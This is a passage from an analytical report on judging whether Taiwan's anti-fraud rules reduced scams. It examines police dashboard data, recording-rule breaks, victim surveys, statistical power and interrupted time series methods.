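After the new rule took effect, the dashboard and the police crime records largely agreed. The dashboard has 19,571 reports for Kaohsiung from January to November 2025, and the city's crime records have 21,208 victims for the same months, according to the Kaohsiung City Police Department's *114年1至11月高雄市詐欺犯罪被害人概況分析* (2025). Nationally, reports on the dashboard fell from 19,590 in August 2024 to 18,150 in October, while recorded fraud in New Taipei more than quadrupled. If reports in New Taipei followed the national trend, the share that the police recorded rose nearly fivefold.

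Since then the dashboard has fallen a long way:

| Month | Reports | Losses (NT$ billion) | Average loss per report (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 19,590 | 13.9 | 710,000 |
| November 2024 | 18,204 | 12.6 | 690,000 |
| June 2025 | 16,388 | 8.9 | 540,000 |
| June 2026 | 11,437 | 4.7 | 410,000 |

The figures for August and November 2024 come from TVBS News (2025), the Taipei Times and Fan's *Preventing Financial Investment Fraud*, whose percentages imply the August losses. Both June rows are from 三立新聞網's *最新打詐成果曝光！6月財損狂降47%* (2026). By July 2026, reports had fallen 43 per cent and losses 71 per cent since August 2024. Taiwan's cabinet announced those percentages in late August, according to 魯's *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (2026). Two days later, King of Computer Media printed them beside Meta's advert removals and presented them as a sign that cooperation between government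 and companies was working. The cabinet and King of Computer Media both took the percentages from the police dashboard, so the two announcements are one piece of evidence.

This is fairly good evidence because the definition did not change, and the data are national and include the money lost. The data support the claim that far fewer people are reporting telephone and online fraud to the police, and that those who do are losing much less.

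However, the dashboard can't show what the anti-fraud act did, because its data start the month after the act came into force. Reports also lag behind the fraud. Investment scams can run for months, so some of the victims who reported in August 2024 first met the scammer that spring.

Individual months are also noisy. Losses halved from NT$12.4 billion in December 2024 to NT$6.1 billion in February 2025, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網 (2025), and Taiwan's financial regulator credited faster freezing of suspect accounts. By June losses had risen to NT$8.9 billion. Published figures sometimes disagree. Police counted 12,742 reports in May 2026, 35 per cent fewer than in August 2024, but 黃 (2026), in *打詐見效 刑事局：仍有虛擬金流、AI詐騙挑戰*, gives a 40 per cent fall between the same months.

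Police forces now also compete on these numbers. In November 2026, Taichung's police boasted that reports had fallen by 21 per cent and losses by 44 per cent over the first ten months of the year, the largest falls among Taiwan's six biggest cities. Ranking forces by how few reports they receive gives officers a reason to send victims away. The automatic link makes it harder to lose a report after an officer has logged it, but it can't capture cases where an officer talks the victim out of reporting.

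Could a drop in reporting explain the whole fall? With a constant recording rule,

*change in actual fraud = change in reports ÷ change in reporting rate*

where each change is a ratio of after to before. The 2024 survey in which 83 per cent of respondents had not reported scams to law enforcement suggests a starting rate of about 17 per cent. For actual fraud to have stayed level, the rate would have had to sink below 10 per cent in two years, when refunds and publicity were giving victims more reason to report. A smaller drop, to 14 per cent, would mean that actual fraud fell by 31 per cent instead of 43. A rise to 20 per cent would mean that it fell by 52 per cent. Reporting probably matters a good deal for the size of the fall, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

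### Repairing a broken series

The simplest remedy is to compare only figures that share a definition. Kaohsiung's police do this by starting their series in September 2024 and not comparing it with earlier years. The city averaged 2,781 victims a month from September to December 2024, 1,985 in the first half of 2025 and 1,860 from July to November. New Taipei's figures for 2025 and 2026 can also be compared safely. Recorded fraud there fell by 21 per cent, from 19,560 in the first half of 2025 to 15,428 a year later, according to *115年1-6月新北市詐欺犯罪概況* (2026).

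Staying on one side of the break means giving up the period before the law. Getting it back requires a splice, which multiplies the old figures by a conversion factor:

*k = count under the new rule ÷ count under the old rule, for the same reports*

Ideally, an authority counts a few months both ways and publishes the result.

Without a double count, analysts must estimate *k* from the size of the jump, and the estimate depends heavily on what they assume about the months before the jump.

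In New Taipei, the old series was already rising, from an average of 539 recorded frauds a month in the first half of 2024 to 1,006 in August. If fraud itself was rising, and only the jump from August to September came from the new rule, *k* is about 4.4. If fraud was at its September level all year, and the earlier rise came from officers changing their recording habits early, *k* is about 8.3.

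| Assumption | First half of 2024, restated | Change to first half of 2025 | Change to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The climb was real (*k* = 4.4) | 14,400 | +36% | +7% |
| The climb came from recording (*k* = 8.3) | 26,800 | −27% | −43% |

Neither assumption produces a rise close to the official 505 per cent. But we can't tell from the table whether New Taipei has slightly more fraud than before the law or just over half as much. The police could probably find out by recounting reports from early 2024 under the new rule, since officers were already logging them electronically.

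A change in recording can distort the figures for one type of fraud as well as the total. In Kumamoto prefecture in Japan, police figures to the end of July 2026 show "it's me" scams, in which a caller poses as someone the victim trusts, falling from 76 to zero in a year. A new category, "fake police" scams, rose from zero to 51. Losses were almost identical, at 453 million yen for the old category and 448 million yen for the new one, so most of these are probably the same scam under a new name. The "it's me" category alone shows a fall of 100 per cent, but across both categories cases fell by 33 per cent and losses by 1 per cent.

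### Records that do not depend on victims

Some records of fraud do not depend on victims reporting it. Taiwanese bank staff question customers who make suspicious transfers, many of whom still believe the scammer. According to 鉅亨網, staff stopped 11,300 such payments in 2023 and 13,580 in 2024, a rise of 20 per cent. Recorded fraud in New Taipei rose by 226 per cent over the same two years. The bank figures suggest that fraud grew in 2024, but much more slowly than that.

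Counts of stopped payments also have a weakness, because staff who ask more questions stop more payments. In 2025, while reports were falling nationally, the police and their partners in Taichung stopped 30 per cent more payments than in 2024. The monthly average then fell by about 15 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, fairly close to the 21 per cent fall in reports.

Other bank records depend partly on victims' reports. 陳 (2026) reports in *打詐成效曝光！詐騙財損年減37％ ATM臉部辨識成功阻金流* that fraud-linked cash withdrawals fell by 1,851 in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, as banks fitted cash machines with software that detects covered faces. But banks often learn that an account is linked to fraud from a victim's report, so fewer reports would also reduce the number of withdrawals recorded as fraud-linked. The police also gave no starting total, so it is unclear whether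 the fall was large or trivial.

Phone networks could supply a better measure, one that doesn't depend on customers reporting anything. When a network blocks a scammer's number, it can still log how many customers try to call it. Calls to any one blocked number will fall even if fraud doesn't, because scammers change numbers, so the useful figure is the number of attempts in the first few days after each new block.

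### Comparing large losses with small ones

People are generally more likely to report a large loss than a small one, so if victims lose faith in the police, small cases should disappear from the figures first. Suppose 1,000 people each lose NT$10,000 and 100 people each lose NT$1 million. If 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second report it, the police receive 160 reports. If those rates drop to 5 and 50 per cent, the police receive 100. Reports fall by 38 per cent but reported losses fall by only 17 per cent, and the average reported loss rises. When minor cases fall much more than serious ones, a drop in reporting is a likely cause.

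Kumamoto's figures fit that pattern, with cases down 6 per cent and losses up 73 per cent, although bigger scams would produce the same result. In Taiwan, by contrast, losses fell much faster than reports, and the average loss dropped by about two-fifths between August 2024 and June 2026. Losses also fell faster than reports within investment scams alone, by 89 per cent against 83 per cent, so a changing mix of scams does not fully explain the drop. Victims no longer going to the police would not produce this fall in the average. An influx of small reports through easier channels could, but it would not reduce total losses by 71 per cent.

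## Third check: what victim surveys show

Police figures leave out fraud that victims never reported, so a fall in the figures could mean less fraud or less reporting. In a victimisation survey, researchers ask a representative sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them and, if so, whom they told. The answers can be used to estimate the amount of fraud and the reporting rate, which are two of the three quantities behind recorded fraud. Both estimates are rough, though, and a survey large enough to track scams in general is usually too small to track AI-enabled ones.

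### From 300 victims to a national total

The Gallup survey of American adults shows how the method works. Gallup ran it in January and February 2026 for the Stop Scams Alliance, a non-profit. The 5,173 respondents belong to a standing panel that Gallup recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. They answered online or by post, and Gallup weighted the answers to match the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education.

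Who counts as a victim depends on the screening question. Gallup defined a scam as someone being deceived into losing money, and told people to leave out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless somebody had tricked them personally. It then asked whether this had happened to them or anyone in their household between 1 January and 31 December 2025. People who said yes answered further questions about the household's most costly scam, including how much the victim lost. Gallup excluded cases in which the victim had lost nothing.

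Six per cent of adults said they had lost money to a scammer themselves, and another 4 per cent lived with a victim. For the national total, Gallup used only the first group:

*total loss = share of adults scammed × number of adults × mean loss*

*5.8% × 267.2 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion*

Gallup's report also gives a higher mean loss of $5,578, but that figure includes losses by other household members. Using it in the formula would wrongly raise the total to $86 billion.

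This estimate is based on about 300 people, each representing roughly 52,000 adults, so a single respondent who lost $200,000 adds about $10 billion to the national total. The median loss across all the scams in the survey was $500, and half of victims lost between $125 and $2,000. If that range covers the middle half of victims, the quarter who lost the most account for at least 88 per cent of the money. Gallup's 95 per cent confidence interval for the total, which allows for the effect of a few large losses, runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

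The survey's funders included Meta, AT&T, JPMorganChase, the dating company Match Group and the American Bankers Association Foundation. Banks, phone companies and platforms have an interest in who gets blamed for scams, but their interests conflict, which gives some protection against bias. The answers about where scams began need more caution than the total, because Gallup did not verify victims' accounts of which platform was involved.

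### Where the answers go wrong

Small differences in wording produce large differences in survey results. Three American surveys in early 2026 measured how many people had ever been victims of fraud. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, found that 38 per cent had, Gallup 24 per cent and AP-NORC (2026) 17 per cent. The Associated Press and the research institute NORC jointly run AP-NORC and paid for its poll. AARP and AP-NORC used the same panel, about a month apart. AARP also counted people whose sensitive information somebody had used fraudulently, while AP-NORC's 17 per cent covers only people who had given away money through messages, calls, emails or online adverts. AP-NORC separately found that 24 per cent had given away personal information, and some of them had also given away money. Switching from AARP's question to AP-NORC's could make fraud appear to have more than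 halved.

Even careful statistical agencies change their survey questions. The Office for National Statistics, which runs the Crime Survey for England and Wales, reported that the share of people who had experienced domestic abuse in the past year rose from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent in the year to March 2026. It thinks some of the rise was real, but that changes to the questionnaire probably affected its size.

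Memory errors also distort victim surveys. People forget small losses, and they sometimes place an old incident inside the period they are asked about, which survey researchers call telescoping. Suppose 6 per cent of adults lose money to a scam every year, and one victim in ten from the previous year misdates it. The survey finds 6.6 per cent. If a new rule then halves the rate to 3 per cent, the next survey finds 3.6 per cent, because the misdated cases happened before the rule, and the measured fall is 45 per cent instead of 50. Gallup limited this error by asking about a calendar year soon after it ended, since most people can remember whether something happened before or after New Year. Researchers can also interview the same people twice and discard any incident they mentioned the first time.

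A survey that asks about "the last 12 months" also makes it harder to date the effect of a new rule. Interviewers for the English and Welsh survey work all year round, so the estimate for the year to June 2026 covers crimes from July 2024 to May 2026. If a rule halved fraud on the first day of a survey year, respondents that year would still, on average, be describing six months without the rule. The first annual estimate would fall by about 25 per cent, and the full 50 per cent fall would appear only a year later.

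Some victims remember the fraud but don't want to talk about it. In the year to March 2025, victims in England and Wales felt shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13 per cent of frauds, according to a survey by the Office for National Statistics. Its interviewers ask about fraud face to face, whereas respondents answer the questions on domestic abuse and sexual offences privately. The Australian Bureau of Statistics interviews by telephone and sometimes lets one person answer for another, who may have kept the loss secret from them. People probably admit more on a web or paper form, so moving a survey online could raise its fraud figures even if the questions stayed the same.

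Other victims do not know that they were defrauded. Someone who still trusts a fake trading platform, or who gave money to a charity without learning it was bogus, will answer no when asked about fraud in a survey. Scam warnings and AI labels help such people realise what happened, so an awareness campaign can raise not only the number of police reports but also a survey's count of victims, though probably by less.

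Finally, the people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random and know each person's chance of selection. In an opt-in panel, people sign up to answer surveys, often for rewards, and nobody knows how well they represent everyone else. Voce and Morgan (2026) used opt-in panels to survey 10,593 people for the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*. They warn that the results can't be generalised beyond the sample, and that victims may be either more or less willing than other people to answer questions about cybercrime.

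Probability samples have a weaker form of the same problem. AP-NORC's 1,133 respondents come from a randomly chosen panel, but only a quarter of the households that NORC approached joined it, and only a quarter of the panel members invited to this poll completed it, for a cumulative response rate of 6.6 per cent. Weighting can correct for imbalances in age or education, but not for the absence of people who have learned from a scam to ignore unexpected calls and emails.

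### Whom victims tell

Surveys from two countries agree closely on how many victims tell their bank, but disagree about the police:

| Survey | Scams covered | Told a bank | Told the police or a government agency | Told anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Household's most costly scam of 2025 | 55% | 18% state or local police; 13% the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal police | 79% |
| AP-NORC | Any scam, ever | 58% | 28% state or local; 15% federal | No figure |
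| Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2023-24 | Most serious scam in the past 12 months | 54% | 8% police | 71% |

AP-NORC's figures for reports to the police are higher partly because it asked about people's whole lives, and some people had several scams to report. The Australian figures come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* (2025) and include cases in which the bank or another authority alerted the victim.

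AP-NORC did not ask victims why they kept quiet, but its other results suggest some reasons. Only 25 per cent of adults were very or extremely confident that they would know how to report a scam to state or federal law enforcement, compared with 55 per cent for banks. Trust may also play a part, as 47 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in banks to help people who report a scam, but only 24 per cent had that much trust in federal law enforcement and 6 per cent in social media companies.

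Gallup asked victims who had not reported a scam why they hadn't. Of these, 75 per cent thought reporting would not get their money back, 64 per cent thought it would not stop future scams and 58 per cent were unsure where to report. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press story, applies the 75 and 58 per cent figures to everybody scammed in 2025. But 79 per cent of victims had told someone, so Gallup put the question to only about 100 people, and the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

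These reasons still matter for judging a new rule, because a law that brings in refunds or a new hotline can change how many victims report fraud. A survey taken only before the law would then give the wrong reporting rate for the period after it.

Victims were also more likely to report larger losses to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 3 per cent of scams that cost under $125, 11 per cent of those that cost between $125 and $1,999, and 20 per cent of those that cost $2,000 or more. This supports the earlier assumption that small cases are the least likely to reach the authorities.

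### When surveys and reports move in opposite directions

In the year to March 2025, the Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds, up 31 per cent from 3.2 million the year before. Over the same period, frauds recorded by Action Fraud, the public reporting service, fell by 4 per cent to 299,046. Recorded frauds therefore fell from about 9.7 per cent of the survey estimate to 7.1 per cent. These are not exact reporting rates, because the two sources cover slightly different people, but anyone relying on the reports alone would have wrongly concluded that fraud was falling.

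A year later, the survey and direct reports both showed an increase. The survey estimate for the year to June 2026 was 4.5 million, up 11 per cent, and direct reports rose by 15 per cent to 348,944. The Office for National Statistics attributes some of the rise in reports to a better reporting system, Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025.

The English and Welsh total is nevertheless a poor test of a rule on scam adverts, because most of it is not scams. Bank and credit account fraud, such as a criminal using stolen card details, made up 2.8 million of the 4.5 million cases and accounted for the increase. In the year to March 2025, the offender had no contact with the victim in 79 per cent of frauds, and contact began online in 32 per cent of the rest. That comes to about 280,000 frauds, or 7 per cent of the total, so halving them would cut the total by only 3 or 4 per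 cent. The true share is higher, because many victims of fake online shops never speak to the scammer, but any broad fraud total is still a poor test. To test the rule, a survey has to publish the relevant type of scam separately, which leaves fewer victims to count.

The official Australian survey, an add-on to the monthly labour force survey, separates scams from card fraud. It found that 2.5 per cent of people aged 15 and over experienced a scam in 2022-23, 3.1 per cent in 2023-24 and 2.7 per cent in 2024-25. Between 2022-23 and 2023-24, the share of victims who told the police, or heard from them, fell from 12.6 to 8.4 per cent. The number of victims in contact with the police so fell by 17 per cent, from about 3.2 to 2.6 per 1,000 people, while the total number of victims per 1,000 people rose by 24 per cent. The share of victims in contact with a bank rose from 49 to 54 per cent, so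 Australians had not stopped reporting scams altogether.

The latest fall, from 3.1 to 2.7 per cent, is weak evidence that scams are doing less harm. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026) reports that about 80,000 fewer people experienced a scam, and phishing accounted for nearly 42,000 of that drop. But the survey counts anyone who responded to a scam, even by opening a link, so better spam filters could reduce the number without saving people much money. The number of victims of buying and selling scams, who usually pay, stayed at about 300,000.

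Voce and Morgan found that online fraud and scams rose from 9.7 to 11.1 per cent between 2024 and 2025, after adjusting for differences between their two samples. Their survey and the official one overlap in time but cover different periods, and they define scams differently. The official survey is more reliable on how common scams are because it samples households at random. The evidence on the trend is too mixed to say that fewer Australians are losing money. Reported losses rose by 7.8 per cent in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre.

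### Why American totals differ so much

Americans told the FTC they lost $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026). Gallup's estimate for the same year is more than four times as high, and the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, puts the figure at $148 billion.

| Total for 2025 | What it is | Main weakness |
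|---|---|---|
| $15.9 billion | Losses that people reported to the FTC | Leaves out everyone who did not report |
| $68 billion | Gallup's survey estimate | Depends on a few large losses among about 300 victims |
| $148 billion | Consumer Federation of America's estimate | Probably depends on an assumed reporting rate |

The federation's total is about seven times the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI, the result one would get by assuming that about one dollar in seven is reported. Applying an average reporting rate to all losses can overstate the total, because people report large losses more often than small ones, and large losses make up most of the money. Dividing the FTC's $15.9 billion by 13 per cent, Gallup's average rate of federal reporting, gives $122 billion. Dividing it by 20 per cent, the rate for losses of $2,000 or more, gives about $80 billion, which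 is close to Gallup's own total.

Gallup's figure is probably too low, however. It covers one scam per household, leaves out children and misses losses that people forgot or hid. Very large losses are also easy to miss. If 20,000 adults each lost $500,000, or $10 billion in total, a sample of 5,173 would contain none of them about two times in three. When it did contain one, that person would add about $26 billion to the estimate. Most such surveys would therefore come out somewhat too low, and some far too high.

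The true total for 2025 was therefore probably above $68 billion, but $148 billion looks high. The Associated Press also cites an FTC estimate of close to $200 billion for 2024. That estimate and Gallup's $68 billion for 2025 can't show a trend, because they come from different methods. An official who compared them could claim that scam losses fell by two-thirds in a year when reported losses rose by 25 per cent.

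### How large a fall a survey can detect

Two waves of the same survey will give slightly different answers even if nothing has changed, because they question different people. The smallest fall that a pair of surveys can reliably detect is roughly:

*smallest detectable fall = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) × D ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the share of people scammed before the rule, *n* is the number of people in each wave and *D* is the design effect, which is 1 for a simple random sample. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives the survey an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80 per cent power).

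With 6 per cent of people scammed and 5,173 people in each wave, the smallest change the survey could reliably detect is 1.3 percentage points. Scams would have to fall from 6 to 4.7 per cent, a relative fall of about 22 per cent. Victims reported AI in 12 per cent of scams, so about 0.72 per cent of adults, or 37 people in the sample, lost money to a scam they recognised as AI-enabled. That number would have to drop by about 65 per cent for the survey to reliably detect the change.

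Real surveys do worse because of their design. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which increases the random variation, and so does interviewing people in clusters of neighbouring addresses. Gallup gives a design effect of 1.4, which means that its 5,173 respondents provide about as much information as 3,700 people in a simple random sample. (The Claims Journal story gives the poll's margin of error as 1.4 points instead of Gallup's 1.6, which is the margin one gets by ignoring the design effect.)

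| | Victims in a wave of 5,173 | Smallest detectable fall, simple random sample | Smallest detectable fall, design effect of 1.4 | People needed per wave to detect a 20% fall, design effect of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 310 | 22% | 26% | 8,600 |
| Scams in which the victim noticed AI | 37 | 65% | 77% | 76,000 |

The formula slightly understates the survey's ability to detect steep falls, because it assumes that the second wave varies as much as the first, whereas rarer events vary less. Correcting for this lowers the 65 per cent to about 55 and the 77 to about 63, but barely changes the figures for all scams. Even with the correction, if a rule prevented half of all AI-enabled scams, a survey of this size and design would miss the fall more than four times in ten. A finding of "no significant change" would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had failed.

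Losses are even harder to track than victims. Gallup's interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion, so the national total would have to fall by roughly 85 per cent before a second wave could reliably detect the change. Even a fall of 71 per cent, as in Taiwan's reported losses, would not be enough.

One way round the problem is to ask about something more common, such as scam attempts. In Gallup's survey, 41 per cent of adults faced a scam attempt at least once a day, and two waves could detect a relative fall of about 8 per cent in that share, even after allowing for the design effect. But attempts have the same drawback as counts of adverts, since scammers can send fewer messages and take just as much money. Answers also depend on the question's wording; AP-NORC found that 58 per cent received suspected scams daily.

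### What a survey could settle in Taiwan

Taiwan does not appear to have a survey that asked a representative sample the same questions before and after its anti-fraud act. The closest to a baseline is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 2024 survey of 5,003 people there, but a repeat could show a change only if the alliance kept its questions and sampling the same. The alliance's definitions are also broad. Its *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) reports that 9 per cent of adults had lost money or data in the past year, compared with the 6 per cent in Gallup's survey who had lost money.

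The fall that Taiwan claims is large enough to check with an ordinary survey. Reports on the police's 165 dashboard fell by 43 per cent between August 2024 and July 2026. If 6 per cent of Taiwanese adults lost money to scams each year before the fall, two survey waves of about 1,900 people each would have been enough to detect a change of that size, even with a design effect of 1.4.

Asking people directly whether they lost money is a better test than using a survey to check the reporting rate. If lower reporting explained the whole fall on the dashboard, the rate would have had to drop from about 17 per cent to below 10. With 300 victims in each wave, a survey could reliably detect only a drop of at least about 8 percentage points, or 9 with the design effect, so it might miss a drop of just over 7.

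Taiwan could still run an "after" survey now and repeat it each year, which would at least show whether later changes in the dashboard are real. It is too late for a proper "before" survey, because many people asked in December 2026 whether a scammer took money from them in the first half of 2024 will have forgotten or will put it in the wrong year.

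## Fourth check: what would have happened without the rule

Even a survey taken before and after Taiwan's anti-fraud act would have shown only how much fraud changed, not how much of the change the act caused, because fraud might have risen or fallen anyway. Evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the act, called the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it. Official announcements usually assume, without saying so, that fraud would have stayed at its level in the last month, or the worst week, before the rule.

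The best estimate would come from applying a rule to a random half of the population, but governments rarely do this with a national law. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" approach in such cases.

### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series needs regular measurements from well before the measure and well after it. The analyst fits a line to the earlier ones, extends it past the start date and compares it with what followed. In one equation:

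*Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D(t) + b3·(t − T)·D(t) + error*

Y(t) is the count in month t, and T is the date the rule starts. D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The error term covers everything else that affects a month's count.

Suppose monthly scam reports follow the trend 100 + 2t, where t is the month, until a rule starts after month 24. Reports then fall from 148 in month 24 to 120 in month 36, a drop of 19 per cent. On the old trend, month 36 would have had 172 reports, so the drop compared with what would have happened without the rule is 30 per cent.

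The same shortcut can make a rule look more effective than it is. Suppose the number of reports in month t follows the trend 200 − 3t before the rule, which gives 128 in month 24. If there are 90 reports in month 36, the official announces a fall of 30 per cent. But the old trend would have given 92 in month 36, so the rule reduced reports by only about 2 per cent.

The equation also describes how an effect arrives. In the first example, reports might have reached 120 like this:

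| Coefficient | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Level at the start of the series | 100 |
| b1 | Change per month before the rule | +2 |
| b2 | Sudden change when the rule starts | −16 |
| b3 | Change in the monthly trend after the rule starts | −3 |

The effect in any later month is b2 + b3·(t − T), which for month 36 is −16 − 3 × 12 = −52. A single drop of 52 with no change in trend would also end at 120. Advertiser verification could plausibly cause an immediate drop, by blocking some adverts at once, or a falling trend, by making later bans harder to escape.

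The standard tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), describes choosing the expected shape of the effect in advance as "essential, yet often omitted". An analyst who tries a sudden drop, a gradual one and a delayed one, then reports whichever looks best, will often find an effect where there is none.

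If the analyst multiplies the switch by t instead of (t − T), the line stays the same but b2 becomes +56. That is the gap between the two lines at month 0, two years before the rule existed, but it can be misread as a jump of 56 reports on the rule's first day. Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected their tutorial in 2020 because its equation could lead readers to make this kind of mistake.

### How much earlier data it takes

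A trend estimated from a few months is nearly worthless a year later. If monthly counts scatter independently around a straight line with standard deviation *s*, then

*standard error of the projection = s × √(1 ÷ n + 12·d² ÷ (n·(n² − 1)))*

where *n* is the number of months before the rule and *d* is the distance in months from the middle of that period to the month in question. In the first example the rule's effect after a year was 52 reports. With a scatter of 10 reports, the 95 per cent margin on the projection would be:

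| Months of data before the rule | Margin on the projection one year after it |
|---|---|
| 24 | ±15 |
| 12 | ±33 |
| 6 | ±97 |

Two years of data from before the rule show its effect clearly, one year shows it less precisely, and six months cannot show it at all. But in a very long series, the trend from ten years ago may have little to do with current scams.

These margins are too narrow if neighbouring months resemble each other (autocorrelation), as they usually do with fraud. The same gang may work for months, and one television report can raise complaints for several weeks. If the correlation between one month's error and the next is ρ, then *n* months carry roughly as much information about the average as *n*·(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.6, 24 months carry about as much information as six independent ones. Analysts can test for autocorrelation and then widen the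 margins or model the autocorrelation directly. The choice of method is still open, and Turner, Karahalios and colleagues ran six methods on 190 published series in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (2021).

A straight line is also an odd description of a count, because it can fall below zero, as 200 − 3t does in month 67. Analysts therefore often model the logarithm of the expected count, which expresses the trend and the rule's effect as percentages. This can change the result. Suppose the reports in the second example had fallen by a steady percentage each month from 200 to the same 128. The curve and the straight line would never differ by more than about four reports over those two years, so it would be hard to tell from noisy data which fits better. But the curve projects 102 reports for month 36 instead of 92, which makes the rule's estimated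 effect 12 per cent instead of 2.

The simplest count model, Poisson regression, assumes that a count's random scatter is about its square root. For the 16,388 reports on Taiwan's police dashboard in June 2025, that is 128, or less than 1 per cent. Real monthly totals vary far more than this, which statisticians call over-dispersion. An analyst who ignores it will find almost every change statistically significant. The usual remedy is to estimate the scatter from the data.

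Finally, the newest figures in a series are often incomplete. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2022* counts 2,369,527 fraud reports for that year. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2023* (2024) gives 2,562,330 for the same year, because other organisations had sent in late data. Comparing the two books' headline totals gives a rise of 8 per cent in 2023, but the corrected rise was 0.2 per cent. In a series that ends last month, data yet to arrive make reports appear to fall slightly at the end, and a minister can wrongly credit that fall to a new rule.

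### Seasons, start dates and overlapping measures

If fraud runs 30 per cent above normal every November and December because people shop more, a rule that starts on 1 January will seem to cut it by 23 per cent. The model can include a term for each calendar month, but estimating those terms takes at least two full years of earlier data.

Governments often compare the same month in successive years instead. Taiwan's interior ministry reported 13,851 fraud cases in April 2026, 13 per cent fewer than a year before, and losses of NT$4.93 billion (US$150 million), 36 per cent lower, according to Washinmura's *MOI* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. This comparison controls for seasonal variation but not for the underlying trend. Because both Aprils came after the anti-fraud act, it shows that reported fraud was still falling, but not how it changed from before the act.

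The equation uses a single start date, but Taiwan's rules took effect in stages, from the act in July 2024 to the first fine in May 2025. An analyst can raise D gradually from 0 to 1 over the transition months or exclude them.

Action before the deadline, such as Meta's rush to verify Taiwanese advertisers, is harder to handle because part of the rule's effect then falls in the "before" data. In the first example, platforms might start early, so that reports fall 5 short of the old trend in month 19, 10 short in month 20 and so on, up to 30 in month 24. A line fitted to all 24 months would then project 147 for month 36 instead of 172, and the rule's estimated effect would fall from 30 per cent to 18. If scammers hurried to place adverts before the deadline instead, the effect would look too large. Ending the earlier period on the day the government announced the rule helps with both problems.

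Other measures may start at the same time as the rule. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* models two interruptions to chickenpox trends in the Chinese city of Shengzhou: a second vaccine dose in July 2014 and the public health restrictions of January 2020. Their effects could be separated because they began more than five years apart. Taiwan's measures came much closer together. New Taipei's police list four anti-fraud laws that the legislature passed in July 2024, including changes to the money-laundering act and new investigative powers. The cabinet then adopted a new two-year anti-fraud plan on 28 November 2024, two days before the platform duties began. Monthly data cannot separate the effects of the plan from those of the duties by date alone.

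### Control series, synthetic controls and placebo dates

A control series is a comparable series that the measure did not touch. If both series would have moved together without the rule, the difference between them is the rule's effect:

*relative change = (after ÷ before, where the rule applied) ÷ (after ÷ before, in the control)*

Figures from Kaohsiung's police show how much the estimated effect depends on the choice of control. Investment scams in Taiwan began almost entirely with adverts, so the platform duties should have reduced them. The table compares victims per month in September to December 2024, when the duties applied only in the final month, with July to November 2025.

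| Type of scam | September to December 2024 | July to November 2025 | Change | Investment scams relative to this control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1,064 | 479 | −55% | |
| Romance | 158 | 138 | −13% | −48% |
| Fake job | 140 | 90 | −36% | −30% |
| Fake instalment plan | 191 | 43 | −77% | +100% |

In the last type, the instalment scam, a caller pretends that an online purchase needs correcting at a cash machine. Investment scams nearly halved relative to romance scams. The number of investment scams fell by more than half, but they doubled relative to instalment scams, which fell even faster. Instalment scams are a bad control because they usually start with a phone call, so they probably fell so fast because of measures by banks and phone companies or because scammers switched to other scams. Romance and job scams are not clean controls either, because the new laws on banks and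 phones also applied to them and some fake jobs are advertised on the same platforms.

Displacement can also make a control misleading. If a rule prevents no fraud but moves 100 of 1,000 advert scams to phone calls, and an evaluator uses phone scams, which also numbered 1,000 before the rule, as the control, the formula gives 0.9 ÷ 1.1, an apparent fall of 18 per cent. If the rule also reduces fraud in the control, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, the formula understates the rule's effect. The best control is a type of fraud that scammers cannot easily switch to and that rose and fell with the affected type for a year or two before the rule.

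When no single control fits, an evaluator can build one from several. A synthetic control is a weighted average of places without the rule, with weights chosen so that the average matches the affected place before the rule began. With invented figures for scams per 100,000 people:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 50 | 56 | 62 | 48 |
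| Country B | 40 | 44 | 48 | 51 |
| Country C | 70 | 80 | 90 | 96 |
| Two-thirds of B plus one-third of C | 50 | 56 | 62 | 66 |

Fraud was 23 per cent lower than the year before, but 27 per cent lower than the synthetic control. Real series never match this closely, and three years of data would be too few to trust the control's weights. Countries also change their rules for recording fraud at different times, which makes them harder to compare. If platforms block an advert in one country but it still runs in others, fraud may rise in the control countries, which would make the rule look more effective than it was.

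A placebo test checks whether a result is unusual by repeating the analysis as if the rule had begun on other dates, when nothing happened. If these false dates often produce equally large "effects", the result for the real date is weak evidence that the rule worked. Taiwan's reported losses halved between December 2024 and February 2025, then rose by almost half by June. Any measure that started in January 2025 would have seemed effective for two months, even if it had done nothing.

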